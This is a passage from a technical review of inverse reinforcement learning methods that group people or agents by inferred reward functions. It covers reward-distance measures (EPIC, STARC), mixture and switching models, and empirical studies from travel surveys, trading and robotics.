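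Another test, which the study doesn't report, would leave out the personal inputs so that the network could not give women, students or retired people their own offsets. If the gap between men and women disappeared, the inputs must have produced it. If the gap remained, offsets attached to traits could not fully explain it, but it might still reflect how common each person's schedule is in the population.

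To check whether the inferred rewards affect the clusters, researchers could apply k-means to the raw schedules, coding only each person's activity in each quarter-hour. If this grouped nearly the same people together, the rewards would have added little. Different groups would suggest that the rewards had added something, though it could be an effect of shaping or of the personal inputs.

The trained model allows a more direct test. A researcher could hold one person's traits fixed, use the policy to generate a hundred days for her and see which clusters they fall into. If they were spread over three or four clusters, the clusters would represent types of day rather than types of person. The researcher could also keep her recorded day and change only her employment type in the input. If that moved her to another cluster, the clustering would depend partly on the employment label itself.

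### Asking people about their days

None of these tests can show that the rewards match what people feel or want, so researchers need to ask them. In *Smartphone-Based Survey for Real-Time and Retrospective Happiness Related to Travel and Activities*, Raveau, Ghorpade and colleagues (2016) show how this could work. They adapted an app that records people's movements to also ask them, once a day at a random time, how happy they were with their current activity. Some people also rated the same activity later, when they checked their travel diary online.

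The researchers ran two surveys, with respondents from 15 countries and territories, including Singapore. The second survey used a seven-point scale. The table summarises the 548 answers that respondents to this survey gave at or near the time of the activity. Neutral answers make up the rest.

| Activity | Answers | Happy to some degree | Unhappy to some degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 139 | 65% | 12% |
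| Travelling | 38 | 55% | 18% |
| Work | 165 | 47% | 24% |
| Education | 92 | 47% | 27% |
| Other | 114 | 66% | 14% |

People were least happy at work and in education, the activities that fill the days with the highest returns in the Singapore study. A statistical model fitted to both surveys also estimated lower happiness at work and in education than at home. In the raw answers, people were happier travelling than in either activity, but it is hard to conclude much from 38 answers, and the app's question covered travelling in general, not the moment of setting out.

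These results count against reading the returns as momentary happiness. They don't refute reading them as preferences, because someone may sensibly prefer a dull day at work to losing her job. The respondents were also different people, mostly observed at single moments rather than over whole days.

The survey gives little evidence of a large, stable gap in happiness between men and women. In the statistical model of Raveau and colleagues, men were slightly happier than women during an activity, but women gave slightly higher ratings afterwards. Both differences were about a fifth to a quarter as large as the difference between being at home and doing "other" activities. The difference during activities fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

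Anyone repeating this with the Singapore data would have to decide whether to ask people for ratings during an activity or afterwards. In the second survey, the two ratings were identical only a quarter of the time, though 71 per cent of the pairs were within one point of each other. Longer periods of work or education lowered people's happiness at the time but had no significant effect on how they rated the activity later. A sum over 96 quarter-hours counts every quarter-hour of a long shift separately, so it might match ratings given throughout the day better than it matches a single rating given in the evening.

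Such a study would be practical, since more than 1,500 respondents to the Singapore travel survey also used the app in 2012 and 2013. Researchers could ask people like them how satisfied they were with a recorded day and whether they would have preferred a different day that was open to them. The answers could show that a person would gladly have exchanged her most predictable day for another.

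## Inferring rewards first and grouping afterwards

The Singapore study trained one network on everyone's data and clustered people by the rewards for what they did on a single day. Another approach is to infer a separate reward function for each agent and then group the functions. Two people who did different things on the survey day could then belong to the same type, because a reward function also covers situations that neither was in that day.

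Qiao and Beling (2013), in *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model*, describe a two-stage method of this kind. Later work on comparing reward functions supplied the standardisation step, which their version lacks. The full recipe is:

1. Describe every agent's decisions with the same states, actions and transition probabilities.
2. Infer a reward function for each agent from that agent's record alone.
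3. Put the functions into a standard form, so that functions that imply the same preferences get the same numbers.
4. Measure the distance between each pair of functions.
5. Train a classifier if you already know some agents' types, or run a clustering algorithm such as k-means if you don't.

Mixture models, by contrast, infer the groups and the rewards at the same time.

### What members of a group have in common

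Researchers can group several different outputs of IRL, and the meaning of a group depends on which one they use.

| What the researcher groups | What members of a group share |
|---|---|
| Weights on chosen features | Trade-offs, for example between travel time and cost |
| Reward functions, compared on the same states and actions | A similar ranking of policies, if the functions are in standard form |
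| Reward sequences | Similar rewards for the steps they happened to take |
| Returns | Similar totals |
| Policies | Similar choices in the same situations |

Grouping people by their own returns is the least informative option, because Ana and Ben can both have a total of 12 even if Ben loves everything Ana hates. It makes more sense to score one common set of days with each person's reward function and check whether the scores rise and fall together. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested this as a baseline in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It works if all the scored sequences share a starting state and an ending state, because shaping then changes every return by the same amount. When the starting states varied, the method gave two equivalent reward functions a distance of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

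Choosing whether to group agents by reward function or by policy is harder. If softmax agents have the same noise scale and environment, two of them have the same policy exactly when their reward functions differ only by shaping. So once we remove the shaping, the reward functions contain no information about group membership that the policies lack.

Rewards could still be more useful in practice. If the records are short, IRL can use knowledge about where actions lead to predict what an agent would do in situations the records don't cover. Rewards can also help when agents live in different environments. Two commuters who want the same things may behave differently because only one lives near a station, so grouping by policy would separate them, but grouping by reward might not.

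### Why raw distances fail

Suppose three women face the Saturday choice between work and the park. For the first, IRL returns the original rewards from the earlier example. The second behaves exactly as the first does, but IRL happens to return the shaped rewards. The third prefers the park, with a reward of 2 for the park and 1 for work.

If we treat each woman's four rewards as coordinates, the first woman is 7.1 away from her neighbour but only 1.4 away from the woman who prefers the park. K-means with two clusters would group the two women with opposite preferences and leave the neighbour on her own.

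Differences in scale cause the same trouble. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward function by a large number moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A function with very small rewards is close to its own negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

### Removing shaping and scale

Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes both effects. It first replaces each reward with

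C(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γ E[r(s′,A,S′)] − E[r(s,A,S′)] − γ E[r(S,A,S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, so E[r(s,A,S′)] is the average reward for taking a random action in state s and moving to a random destination. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving a state by 3, it lowers this average by 3 too, and subtracting the average cancels the change. The term for s′ cancels the change associated with the destination in the same way, and the last term is a constant.

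EPIC then removes differences in scale by calculating the correlation ρ between the two sets of standardised rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

The random destinations are a weakness because many of them can't be reached in one step. In the Saturday example, EPIC needs a reward for going straight from the park to work, which the woman never does. A neural network will output a reward for this step, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that such rewards are inaccurate because the steps lie outside the training data. Impossible steps can easily outnumber possible ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid with at least 10,000 conceivable transitions.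 An agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that use the environment's actual transitions. One version works as follows:

1. Choose a fixed policy, such as taking every action equally often, and calculate its value V in each state under the inferred rewards, without any softmax noise.
2. Replace each reward with r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s), which is how much better the action is than following the fixed policy. This removes shaping.
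3. Divide all the results by the square root of the sum of their squares. This removes scale.
4. Measure the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers and halve it, so that it runs from 0 to 1.

The table applies this to the three women, using γ = 1 and a policy of tossing a fair coin each morning. Each list gives, in order, the numbers for work, going home from work, the park and going home from the park.

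| | First woman | Neighbour | Woman who prefers the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred rewards | 2, 0, 1, 0 | −1, 3, 5, −4 | 1, 0, 2, 0 |
| Without shaping | 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 |
| Without shaping or scale | 0.71, 0, −0.71, 0 | 0.71, 0, −0.71, 0 | −0.71, 0, 0.71, 0 |

For the neighbour, the coin-toss policy has a value of 1.5 in the morning, 3 at work and −4 in the park, so her number for work is −1 + 3 − 1.5 = 0.5. The distance between the first two women is now 0, and each is 1 away from the woman who prefers the park.

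Removing scale also discards a real difference in behaviour. Suppose one woman values work 0.01 more than the park and another values it 5 more. With σ = 1, the first goes to work on 50.25 per cent of Saturdays and the second on 99.3 per cent, but after rescaling both have rewards of 0.71 for work and −0.71 for the park. With only two actions, dividing by the scale preserves only which one a person prefers. With more actions, it also preserves the relative sizes of the differences, such as whether the gap between work and the park is twice the gap between the park and the gym.

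This is reasonable if the groups should reflect what people want, since choices cannot separate a strong preference from a low noise scale. If the aim is to predict behaviour, it is better to skip the third step. Skipping it leaves these two women 3.5 apart before halving. The third step also exaggerates tiny differences, because it puts two almost indifferent people at the maximum distance of 1 if they lean in opposite directions.

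### How well the distances work

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A small distance also guarantees that an agent loses little by optimising one function instead of the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. EPIC's guarantee is weaker because its bound on the loss depends on the size of the rewards instead of this gap. Shaping can make the rewards enormous without changing the gap, and the bound is then too loose to be of much use.

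They also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random problems with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for EPIC, but EPIC's correlation fell to 0.05 with a different way of measuring size and distance.

For a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, researchers had to estimate the distance between reward functions from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimate was 0.90 for two equivalent functions, when it should have been 0, and 1.71 for opposite functions. The estimates put the functions in the right order, so researchers could still use them to find an agent's nearest neighbours, but a fixed cutoff would be unreliable for deciding that two agents differ.

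Skalse and Abate put the halved STARC distance between unrelated reward functions at about 0.5 and note that almost all pairs are roughly this far apart. By their own definition, the figure should be 0.71, which is half the distance between the tips of two perpendicular vectors of length 1. Either way, a distance of 0.6 does not mean that two people have fairly similar preferences.

No distance measure can correct a badly inferred reward function. Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial IRL (AIRL) on demonstrations from a simulated maze. The policies it learned by imitation performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the inferred rewards were far from the true one. Their EPIC distance from it was 0.57 when they depended only on the state and 0.78 when they also depended on the action. The second distance is larger than that of an unrelated function. Errors of this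 size could easily hide the differences between people.

One check is to infer each agent's reward function several times, from separate parts of its record, and see whether the results are closer to each other than to other agents' functions. Nyanhongo and colleagues did something similar in seven settings, including computer games, robot handling tasks and hospital records. They inferred several reward functions per agent, hid the agent labels on 30 per cent of them, and used the labels of each hidden function's nearest neighbours to identify its agent.

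They compared EPIC with a plain correlation distance, which removes scale but not shaping, and with their own method, which resembles EPIC but handles missing transitions better. On average over the 28 combinations of setting and reward type, EPIC identified agents 2.6 percentage points more accurately than the plain distance, and their method 6.4 points more accurately. With AIRL rewards from the hospital records, for example, accuracy was 56.5 per cent with the plain distance, 60.7 with EPIC and 63.3 with their method. Removing shaping therefore helps, but usually not by much. They did not test whether a classifier using the recorded actions directly would have been more accurate.

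### Simpler normalisations

Many researchers only shift and rescale the rewards. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, applied a form of AIRL to 9,404 intensive care stays to infer what doctors were trying to achieve when treating low blood pressure. Their reward is a sum of curves, one for each measurement, such as heart rate or blood oxygen. In simulations, they shifted each model's average reward to zero and chose the scale that brought the rewards closest to the true ones. For the hospital data, where nobody knows the true reward, they chose the scale that made the highest and lowest points of two models' curves as similar as possible.

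This is a sensible way to plot two models on the same graph, but it makes them look as alike as a change of scale allows. It also can't correct rewards that point in the wrong direction. A version of the model that used straight lines instead of curves matched the doctors' treatments just as often, about 75 per cent of the time, but it gave higher rewards for higher lactate, which indicates danger. Chang and colleagues think straight lines fit the data badly and the model compensated by reversing the signs of the weights on related measurements. Groups of doctors based on such weights could depend as much on the shape of the model as on the doctors.

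*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) divides each expert's inferred rewards by the size of the average return that the expert's imitator earns. The program learns how much weight to give each expert from a person's comparisons of pairs of action sequences. Without the division, large rewards could lead the program to nearly rule out many possible weightings after a single comparison. If the division is used to compare people, the result depends on any constant added to all of a person's rewards. Suppose a person's imitator earns an average return of 12 over 96 steps. Subtracting 0.12 from every reward changes none of her choices but lowers the return to 0.48, so after the division the differences between her rewards are 25 times as large as they would be without the subtraction.

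### Navigating a grid and hiring a secretary

Even a perfect distance would be of little use if simple descriptions of behaviour grouped agents equally well. Qiao and Beling tested this with simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid. They added random noise to two reward functions to create 200 agents from each. The agents moved optimally for their own rewards, but a move went as intended only 65 per cent of the time. Each recorded path was only six steps long, so the agents' destinations were not obvious.

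They then used k-means to look for the two types. The table gives the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the true types, which is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to the types and 1 if the two match perfectly.

| Paths per agent | Squares visited | Squares and actions in order | Rewards (projection method) | Rewards (Gaussian process method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
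| 16 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Rewards from the Gaussian process method were far better than either description of behaviour once there were 16 paths. But rewards from the projection method, an older form of IRL, were no better than counting the squares visited, so using rewards was not enough by itself.

The descriptions of behaviour were also weak baselines. The count of squares ignored the actions. The ordered list averaged the squares' index numbers over an agent's paths, so an agent that was on square 10 in one path and square 90 in another was recorded as on square 50. The Gaussian process method was given the exact transition probabilities, assumed correctly that the agents were optimal, and assumed that neighbouring squares have similar rewards. A fairer baseline would estimate each agent's policy and share information between neighbouring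 squares as the Gaussian process method does.

Their other test used the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews applicants one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. Qiao and Beling simulated employers who followed one of three rules that psychologists had used to explain people's choices:

- *Cutoff*: reject a set number of applicants, then accept the next one who is the best so far.
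- *Waiting*: accept a best-so-far applicant who comes after a long enough run of applicants who weren't.
- *Counting*: accept the next best-so-far applicant after seeing a set number of them.

The three rules could be told apart with 100 per cent accuracy using either rewards or behavioural statistics. Separating employers who used the same rule with different settings was harder. Each rule had 300 employers with three different settings, plus some random variation. The table uses the same measure as before.

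| Hiring rounds observed | Cutoff: behaviour | Cutoff: rewards | Waiting: behaviour | Waiting: rewards | Counting: behaviour | Counting: rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 41 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 91 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

For the cutoff rule, rewards had the largest advantage when there was little data, as we would expect if IRL mainly helps by filling gaps in short records. For the counting rule, behavioural statistics overtook rewards at 81 rounds and stayed ahead. The model's state recorded only the current applicant's position, not how many best-so-far applicants had come before, so it could not represent this rule properly, however much data there was.

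These employers had no preferences, because each one mechanically followed a rule. IRL still produced rewards that sorted them well, and for the waiting rule the sorting was almost perfect even though the model could not represent the rule. Accurate grouping is therefore poor evidence that the inferred rewards describe what the agents want.

### Predicting shoppers' gender and college major

Hayes, Bao and colleagues, in *Use of Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identity Prediction*, a conference paper that NASA hosts online, applied the recipe to real people. Each participant went shopping on Walmart.com four times, with five minutes and a budget of $100 to find a gift for someone described in a short profile. The researchers sorted the site's pages into ten types, such as item lists and checkout pages, and gave each type a weight. The reward for opening a page was

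R = w × (M − (n + 1))

where w is the weight for that type of page, n is how many pages of that type the shopper had already seen, and M is the most that anyone would want to see. The computer tried many sets of weights that added up to 1 and kept those whose best sequence of pages was closest to the real one.

Using these weights, Hayes and colleagues correctly classified 67.6 per cent of participants by gender and 66.2 per cent by college major, with majors divided into three groups. They give no chance levels and no sample size. If the groups were equal in size, guessing would be right half the time for gender and a third of the time for majors. But if two-thirds of the participants were men, guessing "man" every time would do about as well as the model.

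The probability that the model gives a random man a higher "male" score than a random woman doesn't depend on these proportions. It was 0.745, compared with 0.5 for guessing. However, the researchers seem to have measured success on the same data they used to calculate the scores and choose the cutoffs, which makes any model look better than it is.

Hayes and colleagues also did not compare the weights with simple counts of the pages each person opened. Under their formula, a shopper gets a higher weight for a type of page mostly by opening more pages of that type, so the counts might predict gender just as well, although they argue that counts would lose the order of the pages. They call the analysis exploratory and say they had no theory that men and women shop differently. The weights describe a type of shopper, rather than one shopping trip, only if a person's reward function stays the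 same from one task to another. They suggest testing this next.

### Identifying trading strategies

Regulators want to know which trading strategies are used in a financial market. *Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification*, by Yang, Qiao and colleagues, approaches this problem with the Gaussian process method from the grid experiment. *Behavior Based Algorithmic Trading Strategy Identification*, a University of Virginia dissertation on the same approach, reports that a classifier using the inferred rewards identified traders in real market data with over 95 per cent accuracy.

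The dissertation reports that this method worked better than one based on linear features. Both are ways of modelling traders, so the comparison doesn't show whether rewards work better than plain statistics about trades. The dissertation also reports a clear connection between its results and an existing classification of traders by summary statistics. This suggests that the rewards reflect something real about how people trade, but if the two classifications largely agree, a regulator may need only the statistics.

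### Clustering policies without rewards

Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch (2023), in *K-SHAP*, skip rewards altogether. Their method is for public market data, which shows each order and the state of the market but not who placed the order. Two-stage IRL can't work with such data because it needs a separate record for each trader. K-SHAP has three steps:

1. Train a single model to predict the action from the state, using everyone's orders.
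2. For each order, calculate how much each feature of the market contributed to the model's prediction. These contributions are called SHAP values.
3. Use k-means to group orders with similar contributions.

K-SHAP groups orders rather than traders, so one trader's orders can fall into several groups. A group might contain orders prompted by a recent price rise, whoever placed them.

Coletta and colleagues tested K-SHAP in a simulated market where they knew every trader's strategy. They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for random groups and 1 for perfect ones. With three strategies and 127 traders, K-SHAP scored 0.50, compared with 0.13 for the best alternative and 0.00 for k-means on the raw data. With six strategies and 5,157 traders, it scored only 0.15, though the best alternative scored 0.07. These scores are not comparable with those from the trading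 dissertation, because clustering without traders' names is much harder.

Coletta and colleagues could not check the groups against the true strategies in real data from the NASDAQ stock exchange, so they measured how compact the groups were and how much easier it became to predict orders after splitting the orders into groups. K-means produced the most compact groups, and a method that fits a separate policy to each group improved prediction the most. K-SHAP did reasonably well on both measures.

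K-SHAP is limited because its SHAP values depend only on the state, so two traders who respond differently to exactly the same state get the same values. In one test, the method perfectly separated a player who always cooperates from one who always betrays in a repeated game. The state included the opponent's last action, so if the two were playing each other, it would have shown which player was about to move. When Coletta and colleagues removed the state, the groups were random. A method that is given the identity of the player behind each action would not need the state, since it could separate the two players by counting how often each one cooperates.

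## Inferring groups and rewards together

The two-stage recipe infers each agent's rewards from that agent's record alone. If a record covers only three Saturdays, the inferred rewards and any groups based on them depend largely on chance. A *mixture model* pools the records. It assumes that each agent belongs to one of a few *latent classes*, unobserved groups whose members share a reward function, and it estimates the classes and their rewards together. Short records are then less of a problem, because the model also uses evidence from agents who behave similarly.

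### The mixture model

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, fitted such a model with *expectation–maximisation* (EM), a standard method for data with missing labels. EM starts with random guesses and alternates between two steps. One step uses the current estimate of each class's rewards to work out which class each record probably came from. The other uses those class estimates to run ordinary IRL on each class and update its rewards.

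The expectation step calculates zᵢⱼ, the probability that record i belongs to class j:

zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ ∏ πⱼ(a|s) / Zᵢ

Here ρⱼ is the estimated share of records in class j, and πⱼ is the softmax policy for that class's current rewards. The product runs over every step in the record, and Zᵢ makes the record's memberships add up to 1.

The maximisation step then updates the shares and the rewards:

ρⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ / N

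rⱼ = the rewards that maximise Σᵢ zᵢⱼ Σ log πⱼ(a|s)

N is the number of records, and the inner sum runs over the steps in record i. The second line is ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL, except that each record counts in proportion to its membership in the class.

Suppose σ = 1 in the Saturday choice between work and the park, and the current estimates describe two classes. In the work class, work is worth 1 more than the park, so members work with probability 0.731. In the park class, the park is worth 1 more, so members work with probability 0.269. The work class has a share of 0.6.

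One woman works on two Saturdays and goes to the park on the third. Her record has a probability of 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.144 in the work class and 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.053 in the park class. Multiplying these by the class shares gives 0.086 and 0.021, so she belongs to the work class with probability 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.021) = 0.80. The table includes two other women.

| Record | Work class | Park class |
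|---|---|---|
| Work, work, park | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Work, work, work | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Park, park, park | 0.07 | 0.93 |

If these three women are the whole sample, the share of the work class rises to 0.61. In that class's weighted records, 82 per cent of Saturdays are work days, so the maximisation step now sets the value of work 1.49 above that of the park. In the park class, it sets the value of the park 1.81 above that of work. The two classes now differ more, so the next membership probabilities will be closer to 0 or 1. EM repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It can settle on a poor solution, so researchers usually try several random starts.

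The rewards affect group membership only through the policies, so potential shaping can't change the groups, and researchers don't need to standardise the rewards first. But a mixture of policies alone produces the same groups unless the researcher restricts the rewards, for example to a weighted sum of a few features, or the agents live in different environments.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested their method on a simulated motorway, where a person drove in four styles. One style was to avoid collisions and stay on the road, and another was to hit every car. After the program had grouped the recorded drives, the researchers gave it a short clip of new driving and tested how well it could pursue the same goals. It did better than a program that learned from the clip alone and one that treated all the drives as having a single goal.

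The algorithm gave each drive its own membership, and the same person produced all four styles, so these classes were types of drive rather than driver. To look for types of people, a researcher must give all of a person's records one membership by multiplying the probabilities across those records.

To decide how to act, the program averaged the classes' reward functions, weighting each by the probability that the new drive belonged to that class. This requires the classes' rewards to share a scale. Suppose a woman has a 0.7 probability of belonging to the park class, where the park is worth 1 more than work, and a 0.3 probability of belonging to the work class, where work is worth 4 more than the park. The average favours work by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, although she probably prefers the park. If the difference is larger in the work class only because its members choose less noisily, there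 is no good reason to give their preferences four times the weight.

### How many classes there are

The researcher has to choose the number of classes, K. In another test, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used 12 paths across a small grid with puddles. One simulated expert avoided the puddles and another ignored them. With K set to 5, the algorithm found two distinct policies and three copies, and the researchers picked out the two experts by hand. Copies are easy to spot in a small simulation, but in survey data they would differ slightly by chance and could look like subtypes.

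Adding classes can also greatly improve the fit when the population has no distinct types. Suppose each person has her own probability of working on a Saturday, these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and we observe 100 people for ten Saturdays each. Two equal-sized classes whose members work 20 and 80 per cent of the time raise the expected log-likelihood by 0.93 per person, or 93 in total, compared with a single class whose members work half the time. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common penalty for complexity, would require a gain of only about 5. It would therefore strongly favour two classes, even though the boundary between them comes only from the model.

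Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim proposed a *nonparametric* method in 2012, which infers the number of classes along with the rewards. Models of this kind often use a *Dirichlet process*, a rule for assigning agents to classes that always leaves room for a new one. If n agents already have a class and nⱼ of them are in class j, then before we look at the next agent's record:

- she joins class j with probability nⱼ / (n + α)
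- she starts a new class with probability α / (n + α)

The researcher chooses α, and larger values make new classes more likely. Suppose α is 1 and nine people are already in two classes, six in one and three in the other. Before we consider her record, the tenth person has a probability of 0.6 of joining the first class, 0.3 of joining the second, and 0.1 of starting a new one. We then multiply each by the probability of her record in that class. Suppose this is 0.002 in the first class, 0.001 in the second, and 0.02 in a new class, averaged over all the reward functions the new class might have. The products are 0.0012, 0.0003 and 0.0020. Dividing each by their sum gives a probability of 0.57 that she starts a new class. An algorithm can repeat this for one agent at a time, including agents it has already assigned, so a class can also disappear when its last member moves to another.

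This replaces the choice of K with the choice of α. With α = 1, the rule alone produces about 5 classes on average for 100 people and about 10 for 10,000. A larger survey may therefore appear to contain more types, even if it samples the same population. The method also doesn't solve the problem of the evenly spread population, because it still assigns everyone to a class.

### Agents who change their reward function

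A mixture model gives each record one reward function. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) introduced hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which lets the reward function change within a record. At each step, the agent has one of a few *intentions*, each with its own reward function. Between steps, it moves from intention j to intention k with probability Λ(j,k).

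If pₜ(j) is the probability that she had intention j at the last step, then after we see her next action a,

pₜ₊₁(k) ∝ πₖ(a|s) Σⱼ pₜ(j) Λ(j,k)

The sum predicts her intention before the action, and πₖ(a|s) corrects the prediction. The symbol ∝ means we rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the two Saturday classes are now intentions of one woman, and she switches between them with probability 0.1 each week. If she had the work intention last week with probability 0.8, the probability that she has it this week is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If she then goes to the park, that probability falls to 0.51. One park visit leaves us unsure of her intention, but a second in a row would make the park intention much more likely.

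The idea comes partly from research on animals. In 2022, Zoe Ashwood and colleagues reported that mice alternate between discrete strategies in a perceptual task. Earlier IRL models of animals had let rewards drift smoothly. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues' method fits behaviour substantially better than inverse Q-learning with one fixed reward function.

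Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, divided records into stretches and let the reward function differ between them. The method predicted decisions better than all the competing methods on data from students using a tutoring system and on three sets of hospital records.

With a switching model, a change in circumstances can still look like a change in what someone wants. If the model leaves out the weather, it would infer that the woman who works only when it rains switches between intending to work and intending to go to the park, although her preferences never change.

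### Grouping behaviour before learning rewards

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the usual order. Their method, CoMI-IRL, groups action sequences by similarity and only then learns rewards:

1. A neural network turns each sequence into a list of numbers. Training pulls two slightly altered versions of the same sequence together and pushes different sequences apart.
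2. The algorithm links each sequence to its nearest neighbours and looks for tightly linked communities. The researcher doesn't set their number.
3. Ordinary IRL, such as adversarial IRL, learns a separate reward function for each community.

They compared it with Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns groups and behaviour together and must be given the number of groups and a few labelled examples. The data came from five simulated robots, with 100 recorded sequences for each of three or six intended behaviours. The table shows the normalised mutual information between the inferred and true groups, where 1 is a perfect match.

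| Robot | True groups | Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 assumed | Ess-InfoGAIL, 6 assumed | Ess-InfoGAIL, 12 assumed | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best on every robot when the assumed number of groups was right, and much worse when it was too high. Assuming too few groups mixes sequences with other goals into the ones being learned, while assuming too many splits behaviour that belongs together. On Pusher, the learned behaviour collapsed whenever the number was wrong.

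Part of CoMI-IRL's advantage comes from grouping first. K-means on the raw sequences also scored 1.00 on Pusher and Hopper when given the right number of groups. The neural network mattered most on Reacher and Walker, where the raw sequences overlap.

On Hopper, CoMI-IRL grouped every sequence correctly but still learned inaccurate rewards. The best rewards it learned were at an EPIC distance of 0.56 from the true ones, while unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart.

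Grouping by behaviour can separate decision-makers who have the same preferences, as it did with Reacher, a robot arm with two joints. There were six goals, but CoMI-IRL found 12 groups because the arm could reach each goal with its elbow bent either way. Mone and colleagues count this as a discovery about the data, and it is useful for anyone who wants to control the elbow. But the true reward depended only on the position of the fingertip, so the two groups for each goal had the same true reward. Similarly, two commuters who take different but equally good routes to the same office could end up in different groups. The learned rewards were also further from the true reward when each group was taken separately (0.71) than after the researchers combined each pair (0.54).

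### Shared rules and shared values

Groups can also form because people face different restrictions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) separates restrictions from preferences when the restrictions apply to everyone. Its model gives each group its own reward weights and applies the same list of forbidden states to all groups. It estimates the groups and weights with EM. After each round, it forbids any state that nobody visited if removing that state makes everyone's observed paths sufficiently more probable.

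In a test of the method, two simulated walkers crossed a grid. One liked grass and the other liked rocks, but neither could enter water. From 20 unlabelled paths, the method recovered both preferences and correctly marked the water as forbidden. It also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither walker had visited them. The data cannot always show whether an unvisited square is forbidden, unpleasant or merely out of the way.

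Measures of fit can miss real types as well as suggest false ones. The test included two real groups, but over 50 repetitions, allowing two groups instead of one raised the average log-likelihood by only 0.033 per path. Shah and colleagues describe this gain as systematic and statistically significant across repetitions. For 20 paths, however, it totals about 0.7, while the second group adds four weights and a share to the model. A standard penalty for complexity would therefore have led to choosing one group.

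The method also assumes that every restriction applies to everyone. If only one group of commuters lacks a train station, the model can't rule out the train for that group alone, so the difference will show up in the reward weights instead.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, group agents by how they weigh values such as safety and comfort. They assume that everyone roughly agrees on how well an action serves each value, so one reward function per value covers the whole society. Agent j's reward is then a weighted sum,

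Rⱼ(s,a) = Σᵥ wⱼᵥ Rᵥ(s,a)

where the weights wⱼᵥ add up to 1. Members of a group share the same weights. Since the weights always have the same total, the groups can differ in what they would trade for what, but not in how much they care overall.

The method learns from answers to questions instead of observed choices. Each agent compares pairs of action sequences, both overall and by how well they serve each value. This can reveal differences between agents that don't show in their choices. In some runs, the method found two groups with distinct preferences that led to the same policy. Members of the two groups would behave identically now but might disagree about a new option.

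The researchers simulated 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights and 28 car drivers with 14 sets. Over ten runs, the algorithm found four or five groups of firefighters and four to six groups of drivers. The driver groups still reproduced about 91 per cent of the agents' overall comparisons. The algorithm is designed to balance accuracy against clear differences between groups, so its groups summarise the society, and their number does not estimate how many sets of weights exist.

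### Switchers in public-goods games

Hausladen and colleagues applied the switching model to people. They pooled published experiments with *public-goods games*, in which each player repeatedly decides how much of an endowment to contribute to a shared project. With an endowment e, player i's payoff in a round is

e − cᵢ + μ Σⱼ cⱼ

where cᵢ is her contribution and μ is below 1. For example, suppose four players have 10 tokens each and μ is 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 16. If one player keeps her tokens while the others contribute theirs, she gets 22 and they get 12.

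Contributions typically start well above zero and then decline. Earlier studies sorted players into types such as free riders and people who match others' contributions, but put about a fifth to a third of players in groups called "confused" or "others". Hausladen and colleagues wanted to know whether these players follow a pattern of their own.

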